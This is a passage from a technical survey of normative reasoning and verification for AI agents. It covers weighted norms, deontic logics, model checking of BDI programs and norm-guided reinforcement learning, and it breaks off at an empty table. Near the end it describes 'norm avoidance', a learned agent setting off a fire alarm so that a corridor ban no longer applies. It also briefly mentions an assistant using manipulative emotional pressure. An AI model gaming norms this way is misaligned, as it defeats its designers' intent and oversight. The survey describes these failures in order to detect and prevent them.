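Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two measures give the same costs, and so the same best decisions, when a problem is both *local* and *truthful*. A problem is local if the conditions of its norms concern only the agent's own beliefs, the agent has a definite belief about whether each norm exists, and whatever a norm requires or forbids is either the agent's own decision or something about which it has a definite belief. A problem is truthful if the agent's beliefs about everything outside its control are correct.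 They assume throughout that every available decision is consistent with the facts and the agent's beliefs.

For the care robot, truthfulness is a stronger condition than the result requires. The robot is wrong about the visitor, but the last two rows of the table still agree because the reworded norms depend on its belief that family is present. The two measures could differ if the robot were wrong about the norms themselves, for instance if it didn't know that the family had withdrawn their rule.

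Rewording the norms can leave a bad outcome uncounted, as Engesser and Ciabattoni's second version of the car example shows. The car must now move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. There is no cyclist, but the car isn't sure, so it stays put and the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind it. The two measures agree, at zero, because the delay is no longer a violation under the new norms.

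For local problems, Engesser and Ciabattoni translate the agent's choice into *weighted partial MaxSAT*, a standard optimisation problem. A MaxSAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy every hard condition and fail soft conditions with the lowest total weight. The translation works as follows:

1. Each possible decision becomes a variable, and limits on decisions become hard conditions. The robot has the variables *leave* and *hold*, which can't both be true.
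2. Each statement about the agent's beliefs becomes simply true or false, since those beliefs are fixed when the agent decides.
3. Each norm gets a new variable, and a hard condition makes it true exactly when the decision violates the norm.
4. A soft condition with the norm's weight requires that variable to be false.

If the robot believes that family is present and that the physician has asked, the leave norm's variable is true whenever *leave* is false, and the hold norm's variable is true whenever *hold* is false. The solver compares penalties of 3, 5 and 8 and selects *leave*.

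The translation takes polynomial time, but MaxSAT is NP-hard, so a long enough list of norms and decisions could still be too large for a solver to handle. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the method or measured how it scales. The translation also doesn't cover norms about facts the agent is unsure of, including the car's original norms.

### How likely it is that the visitor is family

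Suppose the robot can't identify the visitor but assigns probability *p* to her being family. Leaving carries a penalty of 3 either way, because it breaks the hold norm. Holding carries a penalty of 5 if she is family and none if she is a nurse, so its expected penalty is 5*p*. Holding is therefore better when 5*p* < 3, that is, when *p* is below 0.6.

Engesser and Ciabattoni's framework has no probabilities, so it doesn't use this threshold. As long as the robot can't rule out that the visitor is family, holding has a worst-case penalty of 5 and the robot leaves. If only one visitor in a hundred were family, it would refuse a hundred requests to hold the device, for a total penalty of 300, to avoid a single breach with a penalty of 5. Their objection to averages applies to treating all possibilities as equally likely, not to using reasonable estimates of how likely each one is.

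Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, treats the worlds an agent considers possible as equally likely. His Deontic Action Model Logic gives each world a value for how desirable it is. For each available action, the logic averages the values of the worlds the agent would consider possible afterwards. An agent ought to perform an action under a given condition if the condition is true after the action and no alternative has a higher average. Cignarale leaves probabilities to future work.

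His main example is the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are trapped in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Rescuers can block one shaft to keep floodwater out. Blocking the right one saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking either shaft saves five miners on average, so the rescuers ought to block neither. The worst-case rule gives the same answer, because blocking either shaft might save nobody. Yet the rescuers can be certain that blocking neither isn't objectively the best choice, because blocking the shaft with the miners in it would save one more.

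The care robot separates the two rules. The table gives the costs when the visitor may be family or a nurse.

| Choice | If family | If nurse | Worst case | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hold | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 8 | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

Under the worst-case rule, the robot ought to leave. To apply Cignarale's rule, we define the value of an outcome as 8 minus its cost. Holding then has an average value of 5.5 and leaving has 5, so the robot ought to hold under this rule.

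However, this verdict depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. If the visitor might be the patient's daughter, the patient's son or a nurse, there are three worlds, and holding has an average value of (3 + 3 + 8) / 3, or about 4.7. The robot now ought to leave, even though the situation itself is the same. Weighting the worlds by probability would avoid this, because splitting "family" into two cases would also split its probability between them.

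One of Cignarale's axioms makes an action obligatory under the condition "not *q*" whenever the action is possible and isn't obligatory under *q*. In the two-world case, leaving isn't the best choice and so isn't obligatory under any condition, but the axiom would make it obligatory anyway. To fix this, the axiom should also require that no alternative has a higher average.

### Dominance

John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) also derives what an agent ought to do from the values of its choices, but without averaging them. Horty uses STIT logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that". At each moment, an agent's choices divide the possible futures into groups. The agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every future that the agent's choice leaves open.

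One choice *dominates* another if its outcome is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. When an agent has finitely many choices, it ought to see to something exactly when every undominated choice guarantees that thing. This rule requires only a ranking of outcomes.

As Cignarale points out, STIT frameworks don't explicitly represent what agents know. The visitor's identity is already settled when the robot chooses, so Horty's rule depends only on the outcomes for the actual visitor. The robot ought to hold if she is a nurse and leave if she is family. This matches the objective measure, but a robot that can't identify the visitor can't use it.

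One can instead treat the visitor's identity like another agent's choice and compare the rows of the cost table. Leaving and holding both dominate doing neither. Leaving is better if she is family and holding is better if she is a nurse, so neither dominates the other. The robot ought to see to it that it either leaves or holds, but has no duty to do one in particular. Engesser and Ciabattoni's language can't express this obligation.

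When dominance ranks one choice in this table above another, the other rules give the same ranking, since a dominated choice never has a better worst case or a better average. The other rules rank leaving and holding differently from one another, and dominance does not rank them at all. Leaving them unranked makes sense when nobody trusts the numbers, but a robot still needs another way to choose.

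### Ranking outcomes without numbers

Preference models also don't use weights. In *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020) treat an obligation as a social preference for situations where people comply over otherwise identical situations where they don't. A *conditional preference network* (CP-net) stores such preferences compactly by recording, for each feature of a situation, which value is better and which other features this depends on.

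Their example is a town that forbids dogs. A house with a dog should have a fence, and a house without a dog should have none. The network ranks the four cases, from best to worst:

1. no dog and no fence;
2. a fence but no dog;
3. a dog and a fence;
4. a dog and no fence.

The third case is still a violation, but it is better than the fourth, as the contrary-to-duty obligation to have a fence requires.

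When family is present and the physician asks, the care robot's preference network ranks leaving above staying and holding the device above not holding it, all else being equal. The best outcome, leaving while holding the device, is impossible, and the worst is staying without holding it. The other two outcomes, leaving without the device and staying with it, differ in two features, so the network gives no ranking between them. Calegari and colleagues call two outcomes *weakly incomparable* when the preferences cover each feature but not the combination, and they suggest making one feature depend on the other.

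Suppose the hospital rewrites the second norm as "if you stay, hold the device, and if you leave, don't". The robot should then leave, but if it stays, the next best option is to hold the device. If the norm about leaving depended on holding instead, the robot should hold the device. So the hospital still has to decide which norm matters more, but not by how much.

Calegari and colleagues also distinguish being unable to compare outcomes from being indifferent between them. The town in their example explicitly allows people to keep cats or not, but has no rule about bobcats. If the hospital were indifferent between leaving and holding, the robot could pick one at random. In the original case, the hospital hasn't decided, so the robot has reason to ask.

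### Where the weights come from

A hospital would have to replace the weights 5 and 3 with real values. Engesser and Ciabattoni leave this to the designer, who must choose weights that reflect the intended priorities. When the robot knows that the visitor is family, only the order of the weights matters, and the robot leaves under any weights that rank the leave norm first.

Under uncertainty, the size of the weights matters too. The threshold for *p* is the weight of the hold norm divided by the weight of the leave norm. If the hold norm's weight were 4 instead of 3, the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and if it were 1, the threshold would fall to 0.2. A committee that agrees only that the family's rule matters more therefore hasn't settled what the robot should do when *p* is one half.

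It may be easier to ask people for the threshold than for the weights. Nurses might not know what a weight of 5 means, but they could say how sure the robot should be that a visitor is family before it refuses to hold the device. An answer of 60% fixes the ratio of the weights at 3 to 5.

Cignarale assumes that all agents agree on how desirable each world is, though he notes that one could relax this assumption. The family and the physician would probably disagree, and neither paper gives a formula for deciding whose judgment should count.

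### Adding violations together

Even when the weights are agreed, their sum may not measure anything. Suppose staying in the room breaks the family's rule, a violation with weight 5. The physician makes two requests that the robot can meet only by staying, and refusing each has weight 3. Refusing both has a total weight of 6, so the robot stays in the room with the family. If the family's rule protects a confidential conversation, a second minor request seems a poor reason to break it.

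A designer can prevent this by giving each norm a larger weight than all the less important norms combined, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8. No number of minor breaches then outweighs a major one. This restores a strict ranking like N-2APL's, with the same drawbacks.

The sum also depends on how people write the norms down. If two hospital policies contain the same leave rule and the designer enters both, breaking it adds 10 to the sum. Engesser and Ciabattoni's definitions also allow a designer to count both a conditional norm and the plain obligation that follows from it, which would penalize the robot twice for one breach. A designer can remove such duplicates, but partly overlapping norms are harder to find.

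Weights handle contrary-to-duty norms fairly well. Suppose a robot that fails to leave must tell the family why, and the penalty for breaking this norm is 1. Staying with an explanation then has a total penalty of 5, and staying without one has a total penalty of 6. As Engesser and Ciabattoni note, breaking both norms is worse than breaking only the first, whatever positive weights the designer chooses.

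Weights express exceptions less naturally. The suggested way to make a specific norm override a general one is to give the specific norm a higher weight. The agent then follows the exception but still incurs a penalty for breaking the general norm. With weights alone, a customer with a valid dispute who withholds payment has committed the lower-weighted of two possible violations, whereas in defeasible logic the same customer has violated nothing. A designer who wants to avoid this has to write the exception into the general norm's condition.

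### Whether an honest mistake is a violation

Suppose the robot makes the opposite mistake and takes the patient's daughter for a nurse. It stays in the room and holds the device. Its subjective cost is zero, but if the leave norm depends on the facts rather than the robot's beliefs, its objective cost is 5.

One argument for excusing the robot is that it chose the best action given its beliefs, and no decision procedure can do better. If the hospital rewords the norm as "leave if you believe that family is present", the robot has not violated it, but the family's privacy has suffered just as much. The new wording also favours careless robots, because one with a broken camera may never believe that family is present and so never have to leave.

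"Leave if you can't rule out that family is present" is a better wording, since a robot that can't see has to leave. But a robot that is wrongly certain that no family is present still complies if it stays.

It seems better to keep the norm about the facts and record both the objective and subjective costs. A robot that makes an honest mistake has a violation on the objective measure but chose well on the subjective one. Another robot might believe that the visitor is family, stay anyway, and comply by luck because she is a nurse. Its objective cost is zero, although it chose what it believed was the worse option. The first robot needs a better camera and the second needs a better decision procedure, but someone who looked only at the objective costs would fault the first robot and find nothing wrong with the second.

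An institution that sees only effects cannot apply the subjective measure, so it will punish honest mistakes and miss agents that try to violate a norm but happen to comply. This is unfair to individual robots, but it gives their owners a reason to improve the robots' cameras.

Someone else may also be able to prevent the mistake. In Cignarale's second example, Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. Drug *d* almost always works but is useless if the patient has a particular allergy, and drug *d′* works 40% of the time either way. Alice doesn't know about the allergy, so *d* has an average value of 50 for her and *d′* has 40. Given what she knows, she ought to give *d*, but the patient is allergic, so it will fail. Her colleague Bethany knows about the allergy. Since Alice would choose *d′* if she knew too, Bethany ought to tell her.

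The care robot could likewise ask the visitor who she is. Engesser and Ciabattoni's language can't express a duty to have a particular belief, but it can express a duty to ask when unsure. But their optimisation problem covers only one decision with fixed beliefs, so it can't be used to calculate what the robot would gain from the answer. If family and nurse are equally likely, the robot's best choice without asking is to hold, with an average penalty of 2.5. If it asks first, it can leave for family with a penalty of 3 and hold for a nurse with no penalty, for an average of 1.5. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for the delay is less than 1, though both norms require the robot to act "immediately".

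## Verifying that an agent program complies

A norm's semantics determines whether a given run of a program obeys it. Before a hospital lets a care robot near patients, it would like to know that no run of the robot's program breaks the norm. Verification means proving this instead of testing some of the runs.

The property to prove depends on how one reads the norm:

- *Temporal formula*: the formula is true of every run that the program can produce.
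- *Rule with exceptions and compensations*: no run contains a violation without a remedy, once the exceptions have had their effect.
- *Cost*: the agent never adopts a plan when a cheaper one is available.
- *Institutional rule*: every violation leads to its sanction or, if the institution regiments the norm, no violation ever occurs.

### Proof, execution mechanism and monitor

Proof is one of three ways to gain confidence that an agent complies.

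| Source of assurance | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before deployment | No run of the modelled system breaks the norm | The model includes everything the environment can do |
| Execution mechanism that allows only compliant steps | No step the agent takes breaks the norm | The agent is right about its current state, and the mechanism has no bugs |
| Monitoring of runs | The monitor reports every violation it can recognise | The monitor's observations are correct |

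Van Riemsdijk and colleagues' normative layer operates during execution, but a developer can use their theorem on strong compliance to prove before deployment that a particular agent never has to halt.

A monitor needs no model of the agent, but it detects violations only after they happen. It also can't detect a breach of a norm with no deadline, such as "eventually report".

An engineer can combine the methods. If a proof depends on the robot's radio working, a monitor can test the radio during the search and warn the team when the proof no longer applies.

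### Searching for a run that breaks the norm

If a model checker's exhaustive search finds no run that breaks the norm, every run obeys it.

Suppose the search robot is in room 1, and its program has three rules:

- If room 1 is not surveyed, survey it.
- If room 1 is surveyed but not reported, send a report.
- If room 1 is surveyed, go to room 2.

When two rules apply, the program may use either. The program finishes once the robot is in room 2, and the robot then waits forever. The norm "not *go*, unless *send*" is a version of the reporting norm for a single departure.

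The first step is to generate the states the program can reach. An agent language has an operational semantics, a set of rules that determine which states can follow from any state of a program. The model checker applies these rules from the starting state until it finds no new states.

| State | Situation | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Room 1, not surveyed | survey, to state 1 |
| 1 | Room 1, surveyed but not reported | send, to state 2; go, to state 3 |
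| 2 | Room 1, surveyed and reported | go, to state 4 |
| 3 | Room 2, room 1 not reported | wait, to state 3 |
| 4 | Room 2, room 1 reported | wait, to state 4 |

In **step 2**, the checker translates the negated norm, "the robot goes without having sent a report", into a Büchi automaton. This is a machine that reads an infinite run and accepts the run if the machine passes through a marked state infinitely often. This one has two states, *watching* and *broken*, and starts in *watching*. From there, a *survey* or a *wait* leaves the state unchanged, and a *go* moves the machine to *broken*. There is no transition from *watching* for a *send*, because a robot that has reported can no longer break this norm. *Broken* is the marked state, and the machine never leaves it.

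**Step 3: search for a run that both accept.** The checker moves through the program and the automaton together:

1. It starts with state 0 and *watching*.
2. The *survey* leads to state 1 and *watching*.
3. From there, *send* gives the automaton no move, so the checker abandons that path.
4. The alternative, *go*, leads to state 3 and *broken*.
5. From there, *wait* returns to the same pair forever.

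This loop passes through the marked state, so the program has a run that breaks the norm: survey, go, then wait forever. The checker outputs this run, which shows that the third rule fired too early. Changing that rule's condition to "if room 1 is reported" removes the *go* from state 1. When the checker runs again, it abandons the only remaining path at the *send*, which proves that the corrected program obeys the norm.

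The search looks for loops because some norms can be violated only over an infinite run. For example, a robot violates "eventually report" by repeating a loop forever without reporting, and no finite part of that run shows the violation.

The search takes time proportional to the size of the transition system times the size of the automaton. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, so checking a long norm can be slow. The number of system states is usually the bigger problem. Twenty independent yes-or-no beliefs allow over a million states, and three agents with a hundred states each allow a million.

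Some programs have infinitely many states, for instance because they keep adding new facts to their beliefs. In *An Executable Theory of Multi-Agent Systems Refinement*, Aştefănoaei (2011) writes that model checking works well for agents with few configurations, but is only a semi-decision procedure for those with infinitely many. The search may find a violation, but it may also never end. Her alternative is refinement, in which the engineer proves the property for a simpler, more abstract agent, then shows that every run of the real agent is also a run of the abstract one.

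### Institutions in AJPF

Java PathFinder is a version of the Java virtual machine that explores every path through a program by returning to earlier points and trying alternatives. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) adapts it to BDI agents. Developers use a shared toolkit, the Agent Infrastructure Layer, to build an interpreter for their agent language, and AJPF then explores every path through the agents' own programs. The toolkit includes Gwendolen, a simple BDI language. AJPF's property language extends LTL with operators for an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions, actions and perceptions.

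*Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations* (Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer, 2009) uses AJPF to check an institution together with its agents. Like the station program, the institution's program consists of counts-as and sanction rules. The agents sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two sticks to eat. If every agent picks up one stick and waits for the other, nobody ever eats. The norm therefore requires odd-numbered agents to take their right stick first and even-numbered agents their left. An agent that breaks the norm loses its food, and an agent that has no food and has put down both sticks gets more.

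To save time, Dennis and colleagues used three agents instead of the usual five. They built three systems:

- *System A*: all three agents follow the norm.
- *System B*: all three take their right stick first, so agent 2 breaks the norm.
- *System C*: the agents act almost at random, for at most five actions each.

They checked three properties of each system. The table gives the verdict, the number of states the checker generated, and the time.

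| Property | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all agents hold their right sticks, or all hold their left, at least one believes it has eaten | True (8,214 states, 40 min) | False (432 states, 2 min) | False (46 states, 16 s) |
| No agent that has been punished has food | True (8,214 states, 40 min) | True (5,622 states, 30 min) | False (57 states, 11 s) |
| After breaking the norm, an agent either never has food or gets a reward | True (9,878 states, 67 min) | True (10,352 states, 62 min) | True (256,049 states, 15 h) |

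False properties were quick to check because the search stops at the first counterexample. The long searches covered only about two to five states per second, since a single transition can run a large amount of Java code on a slow virtual machine.

Whether the second property holds depends on the agents. An agent in System B puts its sticks down only after it has eaten, and a punished agent can't eat, so it never earns new food. A random agent may put its sticks down at any time, so it can receive food while the institution's record of its punishment remains, which makes the property false.

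Knowing the agents' internals also exposed a bug in the institution, which at first returned no answer when an agent reached for a stick that another agent held. In some runs, an agent written to comply then assumed that it had the stick and broke the norm by reaching for the other one. Dennis and colleagues point out that the bug would have been hard to find with random agents, because the property that revealed it is false for them anyway.

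The experiment provides less evidence about compliance than the table might suggest. Dennis and colleagues expected that System A would never incur a sanction, but this is not one of the three properties. The printed formula for the third property also applies only to agents that hold a left stick without a right one. Holding the sticks this way breaks the norm for agents 1 and 3, but the formula does not cover the violator in System B, agent 2, which holds a right stick without a left one.

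### Enforcement and regimentation in Maude

Programs in the Maude language are sets of equations and rewrite rules, and Maude comes with an LTL model checker. Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote the semantics of the station language as a Maude rewrite rule. Since Maude can execute the rule directly, they didn't need a separate interpreter that might differ from the semantics.

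Their passenger plans to enter the platform and board without buying a ticket. They checked two properties:

- *Enforcement*: (on the platform and no ticket) → eventually fined
- *Regimentation*: always (on the train → has a ticket)

The enforcement property was true. With the regimentation rule switched off, the regimentation property was false, and Maude returned the run in which the passenger boards without a ticket as a counterexample. With the rule switched on, the property was true, but only because the passenger's program could not continue. A program in which the passenger buys a ticket would also have satisfied the property.

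The enforcement check is weaker than it looks. Its formula lacks an "always" at the front, so it applies only to the starting state, where the passenger is not on the platform and the condition is false. The formula would therefore be true even if the program had no fines. Adding "always" fixes this, and the formula is still true because the semantics imposes the fine in the same step as the entry.

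Aştefănoaei and colleagues also show that enforcement depends on when the institution applies its rules. Suppose a driver runs a red light, and the automatic fine puts the driver's account below the bank's limit, which violates another rule. The station semantics doesn't check for new violations after imposing a sanction, so the bank's penalty never follows. One alternative repeatedly applies the rules that detect violations and the rules that impose sanctions until nothing changes, but for some sets of rules this never ends.

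Another alternative is to impose sanctions separately from actions, as when a speed camera fine arrives weeks later. The institution could then postpone a sanction forever. To rule this out, the designer adds a fairness condition requiring the institution to keep applying any rule that remains applicable. The proof of enforcement then covers only fair runs, and whoever operates the institution must ensure that its runs are fair.

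The example of the stuck passenger suggests checking, before any of these, whether a compliant run exists. *Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions*, by Esteva, Vasconcelos and colleagues, defines such a check for institutions in which agents act only by sending messages. In these institutions, an obligation requires an agent that has sent certain messages to send others later, and the check determines whether the institution still allows a conversation in which the agent does so. At the station, a similar check would reveal a ticket machine that passengers can reach only with a ticket.

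### Agents that know their obligations

The dining agents had the norm built into their programs. AORTA is a component that instead gives a BDI agent an explicit description of an organisation's roles, objectives and obligations. In each cycle, it determines which obligations have come into force and whether the agent has met or violated them, lists the agent's options, and acts on at most one.

Jensen (2015), in *Model Checking AORTA*, connected the component to AJPF and added an operator for an agent's beliefs about the organisation. In his example, two Gwendolen agents, Alice the editor and Bob a writer, write a scientific paper, and each depends on the other for some of the parts. The system has 251 states, which take about ten minutes to generate.

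Jensen checked twelve properties in two ways. In one, AJPF generated states as it needed them. In the other, it generated all the states first and then checked each property. The table gives five of the results.

| Property | States generated as needed | Time | Time once all states exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice eventually takes the role of editor | 6 | 14 s | under 10 ms |
| Alice eventually takes the role of writer (false) | 11 | 40 s | under 10 ms |
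| Whenever Alice must write the abstract, she eventually believes she has | 251 | 8 min 46 s | 110 ms |
| The same for every obligation of both agents | 251 | 10 min 33 s | 2.7 s |
| A combination of most of the properties | 251 | 13 min 10 s | 15.8 s |

Every row has the same states, so the last column shows how much time longer formulas add. The longest formula took over a hundred times as long as the one about the abstract. Even so, generating the states took most of the time, so an engineer with many norms to check would do better to generate them once. At about one state every two seconds, this system was also slower than the dining agents. Jensen runs AORTA as an external library, so many of AJPF's optimisations don't apply to it.

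Two details limit what the obligation results show. Alice is obliged to write the abstract before the first draft is complete, but the property requires only that she eventually believes she has written it, so writing it late would still satisfy the property. Her plan for writing the abstract has a single step, which adds the belief that the abstract is written, so the proof would succeed even for an agent that never wrote anything. Jensen kept the plans simple because he was testing coordination, and they are enough for that purpose.

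### Proving that an agent picks the least bad plan

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues set out to show that an agent acts unethically only when it has no better option. Proving that an aircraft's agent never breaks a rule would be the wrong goal, because a pilot may have to break a rule to save a life.

Their agent flies an unmanned aircraft and is written in Ethan, an extension of Gwendolen. The agent's ordinary plans count as ethical, and model checking has already shown that they follow the "Rules of the Air" for pilots. If no ordinary plan applies, or those that apply have failed, the agent requests new ones from an external planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent ranks these concerns by seriousness and compares plans by their most serious violation first.

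In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It has three possible routes, and a higher rank means a more serious violation.

| Route | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), hitting runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left because the worst possible outcome there has rank 2. Unlike the cost-based planners, it doesn't add the ranks up, so no number of broken lights could outweigh a risk to a person.

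In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) report that they can formally verify that such an agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) study a different design, in which a separate governor assesses a robot's options and removes the less ethical ones.

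A proof of this kind shows that the agent follows its ranking, but not that the ranking is correct. The program listing for the brake failure numbers the concerns in reverse, giving 4 to damage to the aircraft itself and 1 to hitting a manned aircraft. Under the paper's definition of "more ethical", those numbers would make continuing straight the best route. This is presumably a slip, since the agent in the paper turns left, but the proof would succeed with either set of numbers.

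Someone therefore also has to decide which properties an ethical agent should have. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that asking affected people for their values is not enough to guarantee a correct system, and note that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. They describe two broad categories of ethical property from their own work and challenge other researchers to approach the question more systematically.

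### Obligations in the property language

AJPF's property language has no operator for obligation. An obligation appears only as a fact in the memory of an agent or institution, as with Alice's duty to write the abstract. Deontic temporal logics have operators for obligation, permission and prohibition, alongside "always" and "eventually".

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, describe two recent uses of such logics in verification. Priya and Rao use one to state ethical properties of whole systems, including fairness and explainability. They apply it, with automated theorem proving, to COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and to systems that predict loan outcomes. Ghosh and Smith, whose work is closer to agent verification, build an abstract model in which each action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and use model checking to analyse the behaviour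 of an unmanned aircraft. Their method also covers multiple agents and environmental changes that alter the context.

The extra operators make properties easier to read and let an engineer check the norms themselves, for example by testing whether the aircraft can reach a state where every action is forbidden. But they don't ensure that the model classifies actions correctly. If the model labels a forbidden manoeuvre as permissible, the checker will accept a program that performs it.

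### The beliefs and the model behind a proof

All these proofs concern an agent's choices, given its beliefs and a model of its environment. Suppose the corrected search robot adds "reported" to its beliefs as soon as it executes *send*. The model checker proves that the robot never leaves a surveyed room without believing that it has reported. This proof is still valid if the radio fails, in which case the team hears nothing and a second robot searches the same room.

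The engineer can make the model more realistic by letting each *send* succeed or fail. The checker can then test a stronger property, that the team has received the report before the robot leaves, and will find a run that violates this property. The programmer can then make the robot wait for an acknowledgement. This works only for failures that somebody has thought to include, and it enlarges the search, because each event that can succeed or fail doubles the number of possible outcomes at every step.

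Drechsler and Plump compare verifying an agent program with verifying computer hardware, where a proof also applies only to the modelled design and its assumptions, and so does not rule out errors in the model.

Those who verify agents reply that the agent's choices are the right thing to verify. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis and colleagues describe autonomous vehicles in which a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions and lower-level procedures carry them out. Certification authorities already know how to assess these procedures, because vehicles with human operators have similar ones. New evidence is needed for the agent, which replaces the pilot's judgement. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying autonomous systems*, likewise treat the agent's choices as central to whether such systems are safe and trustworthy. An engineer can also inspect a BDI agent's beliefs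 and plans, which is an advantage over a pilot.

This is a good reason to divide the work, and it matches the earlier distinction between a robot that chose badly and one that chose well on false information. A proof about choices rules out the first kind of failure within the model, and tests of the sensors address the second. But the reply assumes that certifiers are familiar with the other parts. If a neural network detects people beside the runway, certifiers lack long experience with the source of the agent's most important belief. The proof about the agent remains useful, but it covers a smaller share of what could go wrong.

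### When the agent is a learned policy

A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy, which selects an action in each state, by trying actions and receiving rewards. It has no plans or rules to inspect. If the environment has few enough states, the policy and the environment together form a transition system that a model checker can search as before. A policy that reads camera images has far too many possible inputs for such a search. It also has no explicit beliefs that a property could refer to.

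Normative reinforcement learning connects such a policy to a set of norms during training. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes how Neufeld's norm-guided agent does this:

1. The agent acts, and the environment returns a set of labels for the new state, such as *on road*.
2. Norms that define what counts as what use these labels to determine whether the agent has committed a violation.
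3. The agent receives this verdict along with its ordinary reward.
4. It updates its policy, giving compliance priority over reward.

For example, a delivery robot might have learned the following estimates for its next action. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the lawn | 0.9 | 10 |
| Take the path | 0.1 | 6 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0 |

The robot puts compliance first, so it rules out the lawn. It then compares the other two actions by reward and takes the path. But learned estimates are rarely exactly equal. If the estimate for the path were 0.11, a strict comparison would make the robot wait forever. Treating small differences as ties would solve this, but the robot would then accept slightly more violations to gain reward.

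AJAR, an earlier framework by Alcaraz and others, uses judges to assess the agent's behaviour against moral values. It converts their judgements into a number and combines this with the reward for the task. A large enough task reward may then outweigh a bad judgement, so the agent may accept the sanction in exchange for the reward. The restraining bolts of Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan also use penalties in training.

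Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, is meant to cover every step from stakeholders' views to a trained policy. Stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, may disagree about whether a norm applies. Advisors represent their reasons as arguments that can defeat one another. Suppose a norm forbids a taxi from stopping on the road. A passenger's medical emergency could defeat the norm, and evidence that there is no emergency would defeat that argument and restore the norm. This works much like the dispute and arbitration rules in the invoice contract. The system uses these arguments to evaluate the agent's behaviour during training, and the agent learns from the results.

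Writing all these arguments by hand would take a lot of work, so Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts them from data. He tests the learning agents in simulated taxi environments and tracks their reward and number of violations during training. These counts are useful evidence about the runs that took place, but they don't rule out violations in situations that never came up. Alcaraz lists formal guarantees as a topic for future work.

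He also identifies a failure he calls *norm avoidance*, in which the agent games the norms instead of following them as their designers intended. Suppose a robot may enter a corridor only while the fire alarm is ringing. It could learn to set off the alarm so that the norm no longer applies and it can enter without committing a violation.

Alcaraz's experiments vary three conditions: whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, whether the agent could reach its goal in full compliance, and whether a second goal forces it through a state that defeats the norm. The second goal matters because a robot whose job is to test the alarm isn't avoiding the norm when it sets the alarm off. A model checker would not detect norm avoidance unless it also checked a property such as "the robot never sets off the alarm without a fire or an order to test it".

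An execution mechanism could provide a guarantee by checking each action the policy proposes, without inspecting the policy itself. Drechsler and Plump have built a small program that does this as part of a proposal to include formal properties in the development of AI systems, including language models. The program receives a list of candidate actions, with facts about each, such as whether it involves a deliberate lie or endangers a life. It rejects any action that breaks a strict rule if another action breaks none. It then compares the remaining actions by the number of violations at the highest priority level where they differ. If they are equal at every level, it reports that the rules don't settle the choice, so that a person can decide.

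For a language model, the hard part is supplying those facts. Drechsler and Plump describe an assistant that could either put misleading emotional pressure on a user or present the facts and let the user decide. The program correctly prefers the second option if somebody has marked the first as manipulation. If the component that interprets the conversation does not label the pressure as manipulation, the program may approve it even though its reasoning is formally correct.

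## From written requirements to checkable norms

Translating a written requirement into a formal norm can also introduce errors, before anyone supplies the facts of a case. Planners, monitors and model checkers all take the formal norm as given. If it differs from what the lawyer, ethicist or user meant, even a correct proof of compliance does not show that the agent meets the intended requirement.

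Much recent work on this step uses SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues developed a language for these rules with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and describe it in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025). These experts strongly preferred the language's "unless" clauses to alternatives such as "if-then-else", mainly because they made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

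### The SLEEC language

A specification first lists what the agent can detect and do. An *event* happens at an instant, such as the user making a request or the curtains opening. A *measure* is a value the agent can look up whenever it needs to, such as whether the user is undressed. Some measures come directly from a sensor. Others, such as the user's level of distress, may combine heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice.

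Each rule has the form "when *trigger* then *response*". The trigger is an event, optionally with a condition on the measures, and the response is an event that must or must not happen. Three more words refine the response:

- *Within* sets a time limit. Every ban needs one, because it would otherwise disable the action permanently.
- *Otherwise* gives a fallback if the agent misses the limit. For example, a firefighting drone that films a bystander must sound an alarm within 2 seconds, otherwise fly home.
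- *Unless* gives an exception, with or without a replacement response.

"Otherwise" resembles Governatori's compensation operator, but using the fallback is not a violation under the SLEEC semantics, so a drone that always flies home without sounding the alarm complies fully.

### The curtain rule on two runs

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* uses this rule for a robot that helps people dress:

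when *OpenCurtainRequest* then *OpenCurtain* within 30 minutes unless *underDressed*

A run here is a finite sequence of moments, each with a time, the events at that time, and the values of all the measures. The rule is true of a run if the curtains open within 30 minutes after every request from a user who is not undressed. The value of *underDressed* matters only at the moment of the request.

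| Minute | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
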